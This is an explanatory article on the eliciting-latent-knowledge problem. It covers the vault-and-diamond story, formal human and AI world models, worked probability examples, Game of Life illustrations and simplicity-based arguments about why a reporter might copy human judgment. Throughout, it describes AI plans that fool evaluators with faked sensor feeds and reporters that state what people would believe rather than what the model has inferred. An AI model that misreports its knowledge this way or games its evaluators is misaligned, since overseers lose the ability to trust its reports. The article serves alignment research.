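# World-model mismatch: when a trained model's concepts differ from ours and its answers repeat human errors

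## How a question-answering model can know one thing and say another

World-model mismatch is a problem in AI safety that arises when a trained system represents the world in different concepts from those of the people questioning it. To answer their questions accurately, the system has to translate its concepts into theirs, but training may instead produce a system that gives whatever answer a person would give, even when the person is wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with a story about a vault.

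### The vault

A vault holding a diamond has many sensors and actuators that can work together to stop very sophisticated robberies. The owners don't know how to operate them well, so they build an AI to do it. The AI considers many possible sequences of actions. For each one, a component called the predictor uses the camera footage so far and the proposed actions to predict what the camera will show if the AI takes those actions. People watch samples of predicted footage and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out the sequence that this model scores highest.

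Many of these plans are too intricate for anyone to follow. Suppose one of them ends with the diamond gone and the camera showing a fake picture of a diamond on its pedestal. The search ranks plans by how their footage looks, and this footage looks perfect, so the plan scores as well as one that stopped the robber. This can happen even if nothing in the AI aims at theft.

The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might get past any set of sensors, and the owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. The researchers propose asking questions instead. The owners attach a second output branch, called the reporter, to the predictor. It takes the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language, and returns an answer. If the reporter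 answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owners can reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

The reporter's answers therefore need to come from what the predictor has worked out. The obvious way to get such a reporter is supervised learning. People collect examples, label each with the desired output, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs closely match the labels. The remaining error is called the loss. Here, each example is an episode in the vault plus a question, and the label is a person's answer.

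People can label only what they understand, so the owners might put a weak AI in charge of the vault for a while. Labellers could then follow everything that happens, and any tampering would be obvious. Paul Christiano had described the same approach earlier in 2021, in a post titled *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. His example was an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, it should report the expected merger, and if it expects the merger because it has inferred that executives are in talks, it should report the talks. The training data would cover only questions that people answer reliably. The hope is that honest answering is natural to learn, so that a system that learns it on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly.

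It is reasonable to hope that the reporter will learn to say what happened, because the predictor has already inferred this and reading it off might well be the easiest way to answer. But the labels record what people concluded, which in a good training set matches what happened, so a reporter can fit every label by tracking either the events or people's conclusions about them.

### World models, latent states and ontologies

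A world model is whatever a person or machine uses to represent the possible states of the world, how likely each is, and what an observer would see in each. The footage is an observation. The latent state is the actual situation, including where the diamond is, and an observer can only infer it.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat something as latent if the questioner can't observe it, and they describe two ways in which someone else may know more. The first is better access. Astronomers had inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. The second is better inference from the same evidence. A drone may stream its camera feed and laser range measurements to a human operator who can't interpret the laser data,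 while the drone's software computes shapes and distances from it.

The vault example is similar to the drone example. The predictor uses the same footage and list of actions as the labellers, but it may have a better model of what those actions do. For instance, its model may include some fact about transistors that lets a harmless-looking sequence corrupt the camera's memory.

The predictor's ontology, meaning the basic kinds of thing it uses to describe the world, may also be unfamiliar to us. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who thinks of the diamond as being in one of several places, such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor stores what occupies each point in space. To say where the diamond is, the reporter has to search the points for it and then check which of the person's options covers that spot.

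Other translations may not be as easy. In his June 2021 post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considered a person for whom "tree" is a basic category and a model that sorts plants by some other scheme. He also considered a person who counts solid objects in a bag and a model that tracks small parts, which can drift between being separate things and being pieces of one thing. The model may have excellent information about the bag without having anything that looks like a number of objects. When ARC announced its report, it named learning this kind of mapping between a model's concepts and a person's as the core difficulty.

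### Three answers to one question

The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" has a true answer, an answer that the predictor's internal state supports when translated correctly, and an answer that a human labeller would give after watching the footage. These are easy to confuse because they agree in ordinary cases.

| What happens | True answer | Answer the predictor's state supports | Answer a labeller would give |
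|---|---|---|---|
| The plan keeps the robber out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy robber visibly covers the camera and takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| The diamond disappears behind a faked feed, and the predictor has worked this out | No | No | Yes |
| The diamond disappears through a trick that both the predictor and the labeller miss | No | Yes | Yes |

A careful training set contains only cases like the clumsy robbery and the successful defence. The owners built the reporter for the case of the faked feed, in which the labeller's answer differs from the other two.

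When everyone misses the trick, including the predictor, a reporter that faithfully conveyed the predictor's conclusions would answer "yes" and be wrong. Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is accurate reporting of one's own beliefs, from truthfulness, which depends on how the world is. Eliciting latent knowledge, the general problem of training a system to report what it knows even where its trainers can't check, requires only honesty in this sense, so solving it wouldn't supply knowledge that the predictor doesn't have.

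### What it means for the predictor to "know"

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor can fairly be said to know about the theft because it correctly forecast what the camera would show after a complicated series of actions. After the tampering, the picture no longer depended on what was in the room. They reason that the predictor could not have got the picture right without some internal trace of the tampering.

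One correct forecast of a diamond on camera doesn't show that the predictor accounted for the robbery. A predictor that failed to account for it would make the same forecast and be right by luck. Correct forecasts across many plans rule out luck. Suppose the predictor forecasts an image of an empty pedestal when the robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera alone, and an image of a diamond on the pedestal when he fakes the feed first. Then something in its computation has to vary with the tampering.

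The case is even stronger when a fake leaves traces. In one version of the story, the robber puts up a false screen that rips after he is long gone. It is hard to see how a predictor could foresee the rip without representing the screen in some way. Christiano and colleagues give similar but fuller criteria. They look for a feature of the model's computation that robustly tracks the fact in question and improves the model's predictions because it tracks that fact.

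"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't define knowledge. It relies on human judgment, and keeps that judgment easy by considering only cases where the model clearly understands the question and its answer is clearly wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, but replacing its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years doesn't, because people could reasonably disagree about whether anything had been stolen. The vault story doesn't settle the harder question of what should count as a belief inside a real neural network.

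### Neither ignorance nor deceit

If the predictor has worked out the theft and the reporter still answers "yes", the system has the correct information but gives the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to asking language models what happens if you break a mirror. An early model replies that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one replies that you get seven years of bad luck. The post then imagines asking the advanced model whether the superstition is true, and the model answering that it isn't. Such a model would give the bad-luck answer despite having the correct information, because its training rewarded likely continuations of text, and text about broken mirrors often continues with bad luck.

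More data and computing power tend to fix ignorance, but they may not fix a failure to report information the model already has. In the vault, a stronger predictor detects some tricks that a weaker one missed and the labeller still misses. If the reporter keeps giving the labeller's answer, the owners gain nothing from the improvement, and the system has more information that it doesn't report.

The failure also does not require deliberate deception, in which a system gives false answers to serve some purpose. People can build, or training can produce, a reporter that computes what a person would conclude from the footage and returns that conclusion, whether or not it is right. Christiano's post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the failure as a close relative of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training for the sake of some other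 goal. But he is often thinking of models that game the loss function without also aiming to gain influence.

The diamond would be at risk even if the system had no intent to deceive. If the reporter answers "yes" whenever a person would, plans that fool people still score well, and the AI's search will keep finding them.

### What decides between two reporters that fit the data

Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. If the labellers make systematic mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. If the labellers make no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss on every training example, so something other than the data must determine which one training produces.

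Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process pick one solution over another when both fit the data equally well. Every training process has one, and it usually helps. For example, a reporter could answer correctly until the end of 2021 and then answer "banana" to every question. It would be flawless on data from before 2022, but Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect realistic training methods to avoid them.

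One objection to the banana rule is that it is less simple than the sensible rule. Simplicity can be measured by description length, the number of bits needed to specify something. A description of the banana rule must include the sensible rule plus the exception, so a process that favours short descriptions will favour the sensible rule.

It is much less clear whether the direct translator or the human simulator is shorter. The direct translator needs a dictionary between the model's concepts and ours, while the human simulator needs a working model of how people interpret what they see. The dictionary could be longer than that model.

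### The problem and where it comes from

People train a question-answering system on answers they can give themselves, but the system represents the world in different concepts from theirs and sometimes infers things they cannot. The problem is how to get it to answer from what it has inferred, when answering as people would have answered fits the training data at least as well.

Christiano set this out in his 2021 posts, first contrasting honest answering with predicting human answers. In June, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* added the two differing world models and the worry that the simplest way to get from the machine's model to the human one might be to work back from the video to a human-style situation that could have produced it. The ARC report followed in December with the vault, the predictor and the reporter. Christiano and colleagues say that readers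 who find the problem important should give significant credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who were interested long before them in "ontology identification", the task of matching an AI's world model to a human one.

Researchers still use the framing. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) draws on the contrast between the direct translator and the human simulator to motivate a new training method. Friedl and colleagues restate the problem with causal diagrams. In their version, each question refers to a variable in a causal model of the environment, so there is no mismatch of concepts. They find that training on correct feedback can still yield a system that simulates its evaluators, so mismatch is only part of the difficulty. Mismatch makes only the honest reporter harder to learn, because that reporter must also learn to translate the model's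 concepts into ours.

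## Two world models and two ways to translate between them

In June 2021 Christiano wrote the human's world model and the AI's in probability notation to specify what a translation between them would have to do. With a few numbers filled in, his formulas show exactly how an honest reporter and one that copies human judgment would each answer.

### The human's model

Christiano writes the human's world model as W = (S, P, Ω, O).

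- S is the set of possible states of the world. A state here covers a whole stretch of time. It might specify which solid objects exist and how each of them moves over an hour.
- P is a probability distribution over those states. It covers what the human expects at the outset (cars are probably on roads, fish are probably in the sea) and how the human expects things to change, so that states in which objects roughly obey Newton's laws get most of the probability.
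- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as all the videos that a camera could record.
- O is a function that takes a state and returns the observation that an observer would get in it.

O returns exactly one observation for each state, so a state has to specify everything that affects the footage, including whether someone has tampered with the camera.

A person who has seen footage ω can work out what probably happened. They discard every state that would have produced different footage and scale up the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to one. The result is P(s | O(s) = ω), the probability of each state s given the footage.

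One more function turns this into words. Answer takes a question and a distribution over S, and returns a reply in ordinary language. If someone asks whether there is a cat in the room, and most of the probability lies on states in which a cat walked out a moment ago, Answer might return that there was one until recently but it has probably left. Putting the steps together, for a question q:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

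This person is idealised and never miscalculates. HumanAnswer can still be wrong, because the footage may mislead anyone who reasons from W, however carefully.

### The AI's model and the correspondence

The AI's model has the same four parts, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), where a prime marks the AI's version. Ω has no prime because the AI and the human get the same observations. The states in S′ may describe the world in terms that no person uses.

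Answer works only on distributions over S, so something has to carry the AI's conclusions from S′ to S. That is the job of the correspondence, c. For each state in the AI's terms, c returns the state in human terms that describes the same situation. To translate a whole distribution, apply c to every s′ and carry its probability along, adding the probabilities together wherever several AI states land on the same human state. Then:

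IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The AI draws its conclusions in its own terms, translates them, and then puts them into words. A reporter that computes IntendedAnswer is the direct translator, and one that computes HumanAnswer is the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues describe both reporters with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities.

IntendedAnswer does not use the human's expectations, P, so it can report events that the human considers nearly impossible. HumanAnswer uses nothing from W′, so it is unclear why a system that computed HumanAnswer would learn W′ at all.

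The reason is that the system has to answer before the footage exists. The vault's owners want to know how a plan would turn out, but people label the training examples while looking at the later footage. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which Mark Xu wrote after working on the problem with Christiano for a week, points out that labellers with hindsight give answers that nobody could have given from the earlier footage alone. To match those answers, the system needs a better model of how events unfold than the human has. It can then forecast the footage with that model and apply the human's reasoning to the forecast.

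Christiano writes this detour as a second map between the two models:

c\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The human simulator starts with a state in the AI's terms, computes what the camera would show in it, and then infers, as a human would, what could have produced that picture. The result is a distribution over S, because several human states may explain the same picture. If the AI assigns probability to several states, the human simulator averages their distributions, weighted by those probabilities.

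In the formula for c\*, the AI's state s′ matters only through O′(s′), the footage it would produce. Two states with identical footage therefore get identical translations, and anything else the AI has inferred has no effect on the answer.

### The vault in numbers

Suppose the vault's owner thinks there is a 1% chance that someone steals the diamond under a given plan. The owner also thinks that only one theft in a thousand comes with a faked camera feed. The owner's model then has these states:

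- REAL: the diamond is on its pedestal and the camera works. The probability is 0.99.
- OPEN: a thief has taken the diamond and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The probability is 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999.
- FAKE: a thief has taken the diamond and the camera shows a false image of it. The probability is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001.

The footage shows a diamond, so the owner discards OPEN. The two remaining states have a total probability of 0.99001, so the probability of REAL is now 0.99/0.99001, or about 99.999%, and the probability of FAKE is about 1 in 99,000.

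The AI considers the same footage and list of actions. The actions look harmless to the owner, so they don't change the owner's probabilities. The AI's model includes the fact that this sequence corrupts the camera's memory, so the AI assigns 99% to FAKE′, its own version of the faked theft, and 1% to REAL′.

The correspondence maps FAKE′ to FAKE and REAL′ to REAL, so the direct translator gives a 1% chance that the diamond is there and answers "no". The human simulator uses c\*. Because the camera shows a diamond in both of the AI's states, c\* maps each of them to the owner's conclusion, which puts 99.999% on REAL. The average of these two identical distributions is the same distribution, so the human simulator answers "yes" with near certainty. It would do the same if the AI assigned the theft a probability of 99.9999%.

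Two untampered cases show why nobody would notice this in ordinary use. The last two columns give each reporter's probability that the diamond is on the pedestal.

| What happens | The AI's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works and the camera shows the diamond | 99.9% sure the diamond is there | 99.9%, "yes" | 99.999%, "yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Certain it is gone | 0%, "no" | 0%, "no" |
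| A thief takes the diamond behind a faked feed | 99% sure it is gone | 1%, "no" | 99.999%, "yes" |

With these numbers, making the owner more suspicious of cameras would hardly help. Suppose the owner believed that every thief fakes the feed. FAKE would then have a prior probability of 0.01, and on seeing the diamond the owner would still be 99% sure that it was safe. To reach the AI's conclusion, the owner would have to think a faked theft 99 times as likely as a safe diamond before looking at the picture. The AI reaches that conclusion because its model includes what the actions do, which the owner's model leaves out.

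The human simulator's errors also appear abruptly. If the fake image flickers once in a way that a person would notice, both c\* and c map the AI's state to FAKE. Without the flicker, c\* switches to REAL, while c still returns FAKE. Some proposed training methods try to exploit this difference.

### A world made of cells

In the vault example, the owner and the AI use the same concepts. Both of their world models include a diamond, a thief and a camera that someone can fake, so c only has to match each state with its counterpart, and they disagree only about probabilities. In Xu's example, the concepts differ too.

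It takes place in the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead.

In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, the grid is all of reality, and the human sees it only coarsely. The human's camera covers a region of ten billion by ten billion cells, divided into blocks of ten million by ten million. Every hundred million steps, it takes a picture made of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, each giving the count of live cells in one block.

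The human's world model contains "still life", which doesn't change, "soup", which churns unpredictably, and "gliders", which travel diagonally, but it has no concept of a cell pattern. Under its rough rules, soup may grow, shrink, settle into still life or produce a glider, and still life stays as it is until soup or a glider hits it. The AI receives the same block counts as the human, but a state in its model specifies every cell, and its P′ follows Conway's rules exactly.

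Two small patterns are enough to show how the translations come apart. In the drawing below, # stands for a live cell.

```
Beehive     Toad, even steps     Toad, odd steps
 .##.            ....                 ..#.
 #..#            .###                 #..#
 .##.            ###.                 #..#
 ....            ....                 .#..
```

Every live cell in the beehive has exactly two live neighbours, so all six survive. The two dead cells in the middle have five live neighbours each, and no dead cell outside has more than two, so no dead cell comes alive and the beehive never changes.

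The toad alternates between two shapes. In its even-step shape, the two cells at the outer ends of the rows have two live neighbours each and survive. The other four have four live neighbours each and die. Four dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, which gives the odd-step shape. LifeWiki's *Toad* lists it as a six-cell pattern that repeats every two steps. A camera that shows only the number of live cells displays a six for both the beehive and the toad at every step.

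Suppose the human initially thinks a block is equally likely to be "still" or "changing", and believes a changing block has a 1% chance of keeping the same count for as long as this one has. After a long run of sixes, the human's probability of "still" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 99%.

Suppose the AI has inferred that the block holds a toad. It could do this from earlier frames if the only arrangements of cells that fit their counts end in a toad. The human saw those frames too but can't infer anything from them using rough rules. When asked whether anything in the block is changing, the direct translator applies c, which has to compare the cells from one step to the next and return "changing" if any differ, so it answers "yes". The human simulator reduces the toad to a row of sixes and answers "no".

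In Xu's version of the trick, a soup regulates its cell count to pass for still life. In his example, a human sends a glider through a distant area to find out whether it is empty. If the glider comes out on the other side, the area was empty. Soup could knock the glider off course, so the human builds thick walls of still life around its path. An adversary then turns part of a wall into self-regulating soup and uses the breach to disturb the glider. A reporter that works back from the block counts would report intact walls throughout.

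His example also shows the direct translator reporting something that the human considers almost impossible. The human doesn't know about glider guns, which are patterns that emit gliders indefinitely, and takes them for ordinary soup. P would therefore give almost no probability to a billion gliders coming from one patch of soup. The AI may be sure that they are coming, and c can easily translate that into human terms because the human knows what a glider is. The human simulator might well predict the gliders too if they show up in the counts, so the two reporters can agree even about a very surprising event.

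Christiano and colleagues later wrote a version of this example as computer code. The human in their version thinks in terms of a short list of objects, each with a size and a typical behaviour. One object, called D, has size five and moves diagonally, so a D at (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34. The AI has only five live cells whose arrangement keeps re-forming a little further along, with no object corresponding to D.

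The direct translator estimates how likely an object is to be at a given place and time by looking up the cell pattern that corresponds to the object, then adding up the AI's probability for every state in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator goes through the same AI states, reduces each to its cell counts, and works out the probability a person would assign to the object being there, given those counts. It then averages the results, weighted by the AI's probabilities. The direct translator needs a cell pattern for every object on the list, while the human simulator instead needs the human's beliefs about how objects behave.

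### Two routes to a copied error

A reporter could also give human answers more literally, by looking up what the labeller is going to write and returning that. The predictor may have an excellent model of people, because people are part of the world it predicts. Christiano had described this strategy before he wrote down the two world models. It is easy to confuse with HumanAnswer because both answer "yes" when the feed is fake.

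They give different answers when the labeller does something other than reason from the footage. Suppose the camera plainly shows a thief leaving with the diamond, but the labeller will write "yes, it's still there" because the thief has threatened them. A reporter that predicts the labeller's response answers "yes", while one that computes HumanAnswer answers "no", because the footage rules out every state in which the diamond is still there. Or suppose one labeller is sleepy on night shifts and misses things that another would catch. Predicting the labeller's response then requires knowing who is on duty, whereas HumanAnswer doesn't depend on the shift.

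This follows from what HumanAnswer contains, which is P, O, the function Answer and some footage. None of these refers to a labeller. One could compute HumanAnswer for a vault on an unmanned space station, with no people in the AI's model of the scene. Computing it does require knowing which states of the world people consider, how likely they think each state is, and what they expect to see in each. This is knowledge about how people in general interpret evidence, and it doesn't predict what a particular person will do on a particular day.

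The distinction affects which remedies would work. If developers kept all information about people out of the predictor's training data, the reporter would have no ready-made model of people to use. But they would still have to train the reporter on questions and human answers, and a large set of human answers reveals a good deal about the world model behind them. The reporter could learn P and O from those answers alone.

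Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter trained together with the predictor will almost inevitably reuse whatever the predictor has learned about people. But blocking that reuse wouldn't stop the reporter from building its own model of human reasoning. They therefore concentrate on a reporter that simulates human inference by itself, which could arise with a predictor in any domain, including one that never has to predict people.

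### Answers chosen to score well

So far the reporter has learned from answers people wrote. People might instead score the reporter's answers, and then the highest-scoring answer may differ from what a person would have said.

Christiano considers a simplified version in which the AI outputs a probability distribution p over the human's states S. Later a human judge sees the footage ω and awards a score, r(p, ω). The policy he calls InstrumentalAnswer outputs whichever p has the highest expected score:

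InstrumentalAnswer = the p that maximises E[r(p, ω)], with ω drawn from the AI's own forecast of the footage

By definition, no policy has a higher expected score than InstrumentalAnswer. How much it differs from HumanAnswer depends on how the judge scores. Suppose the AI can predict the footage, and the judge rewards a distribution p for matching the conclusion she draws from it. The best p is then that conclusion, so InstrumentalAnswer and HumanAnswer are the same.

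Now suppose the diamond is in one of two closed boxes, A and B, and the footage shows only the lids, so the judge can't tell which. Based on the details of the plan, the AI assigns a 99% probability to A. IntendedAnswer reports that 99%, while HumanAnswer splits its probability evenly between the boxes. The judge has no grounds for preferring the more definite answer, so if she gives full marks to any distribution that fits the footage, both answers score the same.

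A penalty on uncertainty breaks the tie. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for an even split between two options and about 0.08 bits for a 99-to-1 split. If the judge subtracts points in proportion to entropy, IntendedAnswer beats HumanAnswer. Christiano notes this possibility, and adds that requiring certain events to be independent in p might also rule out HumanAnswer.

The penalty also separates HumanAnswer from InstrumentalAnswer, which is less desirable. The best-scoring distribution now puts all of its probability on one box. Certainty about B scores as well as certainty about A because the judge can't see into either box, so the penalty rewards the reporter for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

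In the vault example, the same penalty works against the honest answer. Given the faked footage, HumanAnswer assigns a 99.999% probability to the diamond being safe, with an entropy of about 0.0002 bits. IntendedAnswer assigns a 99% probability to the diamond being gone, with an entropy of 0.08 bits. The honest answer is less certain, so it loses more points. Penalising uncertainty can favour honest answers when the evidence leaves people undecided, but it doesn't here because a good fake leaves them confident.

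*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes another way such a penalty can backfire, when developers use it to train the map between the two models. Suppose they reward the map for producing human states whose future the human's rules predict with confidence. Those rules are vague about soup but precise about an empty grid, which stays empty. A map that translated every situation into an empty grid would satisfy the requirement perfectly but be useless.

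### What the idealisation leaves out

Christiano says he doesn't think human cognition works the way his formalism describes. He uses it as a simple case containing a difficulty he expects to persist in more realistic ones.

HumanAnswer's most obvious omission is human fallibility. Real labellers get tired, misread questions and overlook possibilities. Christiano hopes that careful methods of collecting answers could bring the labels close to the ideal. But nobody could carry out the inference exactly, even in principle. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who writes some text and encrypts it. An observer of equal ability who sees only the encrypted version would need an impossibly long time to work out the original. The formula for HumanAnswer assumes that the observer knows how likely each possible text is. A real human simulator would have to use the best approximation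 it could compute.

The AI's side is just as simplified. A trained network may mix rules of thumb, separate models for separate situations, and deduction, and it may have no distinct part that we could label P′. Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic predictor to do something like probabilistic inference at least some of the time, and they doubt that the messier parts would make an honest reporter easier to train. An earlier draft of their report covered other kinds of reasoner, including one that makes deductions in formal logic, and they found no important difference.

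Xu's grid doesn't model people and cameras as part of the world. His human looks at the board from outside, and nothing on the board can interfere with the human or the counting. In reality, someone can interfere with the camera or the person watching it. Xu and Christiano thought adding this would make the problem harder, so they tried the simpler version first.

The most important assumption is that c exists. Christiano assumes that the human's model is rich enough for an intended correspondence to make sense, and he accepts that c will omit facts for which people have no concept. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise account of what makes a correspondence correct. Their intuition is that the AI's model predicts well because it corresponds to reality in some way, that the human's model also corresponds to reality, and that a direct translator would combine the two correspondences.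 We don't need a general account for the vault and grid examples, because the right translation is obvious.

For the same reason, these examples support a limited conclusion. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work however the predictor reasons, so they reject a method if there is even one coherent case in which it could produce a human simulator. The formalism can't establish how often real training would produce one.

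## Why copying human inference may be easier to learn

Christiano argued in his 2021 posts that a human simulator may be simpler to specify than a direct translator, in which case a training process that prefers simple solutions would tend to find it. This is a stronger reason for worry than the mere possibility of a human simulator, which is weak grounds on its own because training could produce many odd systems.

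*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the standard definition of an idealised learner with this preference. Every possible rule has a description length in bits, and the learner picks the shortest rule that fits the data. Short descriptions are scarce, because at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A softer version gives each rule a starting probability that halves with every extra bit. A rule 10 bits longer than its rival therefore starts out about a thousand times less likely, and data that both rules fit equally well don't change that ratio.

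### Looking up the answer in a model of people

In May 2021, Christiano considered a system that takes video of the recent past and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People write the training answers after finding out what happened.

To predict such events well, the system needs a world model with people in it. Some of those people write training answers, so the world model already predicts what they will write. A copying head (an output branch that returns human answers) only has to locate the part of the world model that represents what goes into the training set. It can treat the question as a string of characters that somebody reads and responds to. An honest head has to connect "train", "home" and every other word to the system's own representation of the world, and Christiano expected much of the information in those connections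 to be incompressible.

In his illustrative figures, the world model takes about a trillion bits, the honest head 10,000 and the copying head 1,000. Both systems include the same world model, so the honest system is 9,000 bits longer, which makes the copying system 2^9,000 times as likely at the outset. That ratio has 2,710 digits, so the argument holds even if the figures are wrong, as long as the honest head really is longer.

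Copying may not be easier to learn, because a world model that predicts what people say must contain a great deal about what words mean, and the honest head could reuse it. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, thought it very plausible that this would remove the copying head's advantage. He also described two cases in which it wouldn't. The world model might represent people as networks of neurons, from which a head couldn't easily read the meaning of a word. Or it might contain a usable account of how people connect words to the world, including their biases and mistakes. The simplest way to reuse that account would be to copy it whole, and the honest head would then repeat the mistakes.

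Another objection is that a text answer can be correctly worded in many ways, and a head that has to match the label must guess which wording a person would choose. A commenter on Hubinger's post extended this to open questions, where an honest speaker has to decide which true things are worth mentioning. Deciding this as a person would seems to require predicting a person. Both heads would then need to model people, which makes the honest head harder to learn because it would need both the dictionary and the pointer. Christiano's answer was to stop training on exact labels. People would instead compare two answers and penalise one only when it was clearly worse, so a true answer would not be penalised for unusual wording.

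The argument also assumes that the system has to predict people. A system that forecasts the weather on an uninhabited planet doesn't, so its reporter would have no model of human inference to reuse.

### Making the honest head pay for itself

The honest system in effect describes language twice, once when it describes the people who speak it and again in its honest head. The copying system describes the people and gets the language from them. Christiano's May 2021 post also proposed a remedy, which was to describe the language first and use that description to save bits when describing the people.

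His proposal gives one system a shared world model and two heads, one honest and one copying. Its developers also need a set of questions that people answer correctly, so that the two heads should agree on all of them. The learner then settles the system's parameters in two stages:

1. It specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000 = N/2 + 11,000 bits.
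2. It fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, but considers only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

Without the restriction, the second stage would take another N/2 bits and the total would be N + 11,000, which is more than either system takes alone. The restriction saves bits by shrinking the set of options. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, but if a known condition leaves only 32 of them, picking one takes 5.

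Here the condition is very hard to meet. The copying head reports what the people in the world model would say, but those people are still unspecified when the second stage begins. Almost every way of specifying them produces people who misuse language, so their answers disagree with the honest head's. Christiano supposes that a random choice of people would use language correctly with probability 2^−10,000, the same probability that a random head of the honest kind would. Requiring agreement then reduces the second stage by 10,000 bits, to N/2 − 10,000. The total is (N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits, exactly what the copying system needs.

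One reader objected that the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the heads. Christiano replied that the saving depends on how rarely a randomly specified person would answer correctly, not on how many bits it takes to specify the copying head, which looks up that person's answers.

A system with two identical heads gets no saving, because the heads agree whatever the people are like.

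| Heads | Cost of the heads | Saved by requiring agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest, one copying | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Both honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Both copying | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |

The proposal therefore produces a tie at best. Christiano suggested breaking the tie with a second, more careful labelling process that draws on extra footage, several people's answers and help from AI systems. The developers would add questions on which this process catches the ordinary labellers' mistakes. A head that copies the ordinary labellers fails on those questions. A head that copies the careful process passes, but Christiano supposes that it takes 2,000 bits, for a total of N + 2,000. Pairing an honest head with a head that copies ordinary labellers still takes N + 1,000, so it has a 1,000-bit advantage. He called the assumptions behind this calculation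 somewhat heroic.

The training questions must be rich enough that people who misuse language would almost never answer all of them correctly by accident. The labels must also be right, because otherwise a head that reproduces labelling mistakes would fit better. Finally, random world models must not be especially good at producing competent speakers. Christiano imagines a world model that simulates physics from the big bang until language users evolve. It would produce competent speakers quite often, so their agreement with the honest head would be less surprising and would save fewer bits.

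Ordinary training wouldn't achieve this saving by itself, because a system that stored only the short description "the people for whom both heads agree" would have to search for those people every time it ran. Christiano's two stages move the search into training, where it would still take a lot of computation. He thought the details of his scheme were fairly unlikely to work.

### How a copying system could claim the same discount

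Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and analysed it as a contest. A defender proposes a way to score systems by simplicity, and an attacker looks for a system that answers as a human would but scores at least as well as the honest one.

Under the proposal, a world model takes fewer bits to specify if it satisfies a condition chosen in the first stage. That condition doesn't have to be agreement between an honest head and a copying head. An attacker can leave the entire world model to the second stage and require only that it be logically consistent. Most random world models are inconsistent, so this may save a lot of bits. The defender can then require both consistency and agreement, but the savings may overlap. If consistency already determines part of how people use language, requiring agreement can't save those bits again, so it doesn't make up for all the bits needed to specify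 the honest head.

A stronger attack uses the training data. If one part of each training video is enough to predict another part, the copying system can require its world model to make these predictions correctly. Few world models would do so without describing the world accurately, including its people and their language. This requirement therefore gives the copying system a shorter way to specify nearly all of its world model, and requiring agreement can shorten the description only a little further. Hubinger considered this probably the most damaging attack on the original proposal.

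He tried to block it by checking agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition would contain no information about the training data. But people can't answer every question about every input, and an honest head should disagree with them where they are confused, so the check has to apply only to questions that the people in the world model ought to understand. An attacker can then fill the world model with people who understand nothing. The check never applies to them, they take very little information to describe, and requiring agreement no longer shortens the overall description. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it essentially fatal to the repaired version.

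A subtler attack, which works on both versions, is for the learner to choose people whose behaviour keeps the world simple. If these people never decide to live for a million years, the two heads never have to agree about what people that old would do, and no training example contradicts the learner's choice.

Hubinger also questioned the division into stages. Christiano modelled the preference for simplicity as a preference for small parameter changes, measured by the sum of their squares. That measure favours spreading a computation evenly over all the parameters, whether or not the proposal needs it divided that way. A measure based on absolute values does not favour even spreading, and nobody knows which measure better describes a neural network.

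These attacks defeat particular remedies but don't show that the honest head is longer. Hubinger said that a gap in length might well not exist, then assumed one for the sake of the analysis.

### Reasoning as a person would

A human simulator can also carry out human inference itself, without looking up any particular person. It then shares only some parts with the direct translator.

| Component | Direct translator | Human simulator |
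|---|---|---|
| The AI's world model, W′ | Needed | Needed |
| The human's possible states, S, and the function Answer | Needed | Needed |
| The correspondence, c | Needed | Not needed |
| Human expectations and observations, P and O | Not needed | Needed |

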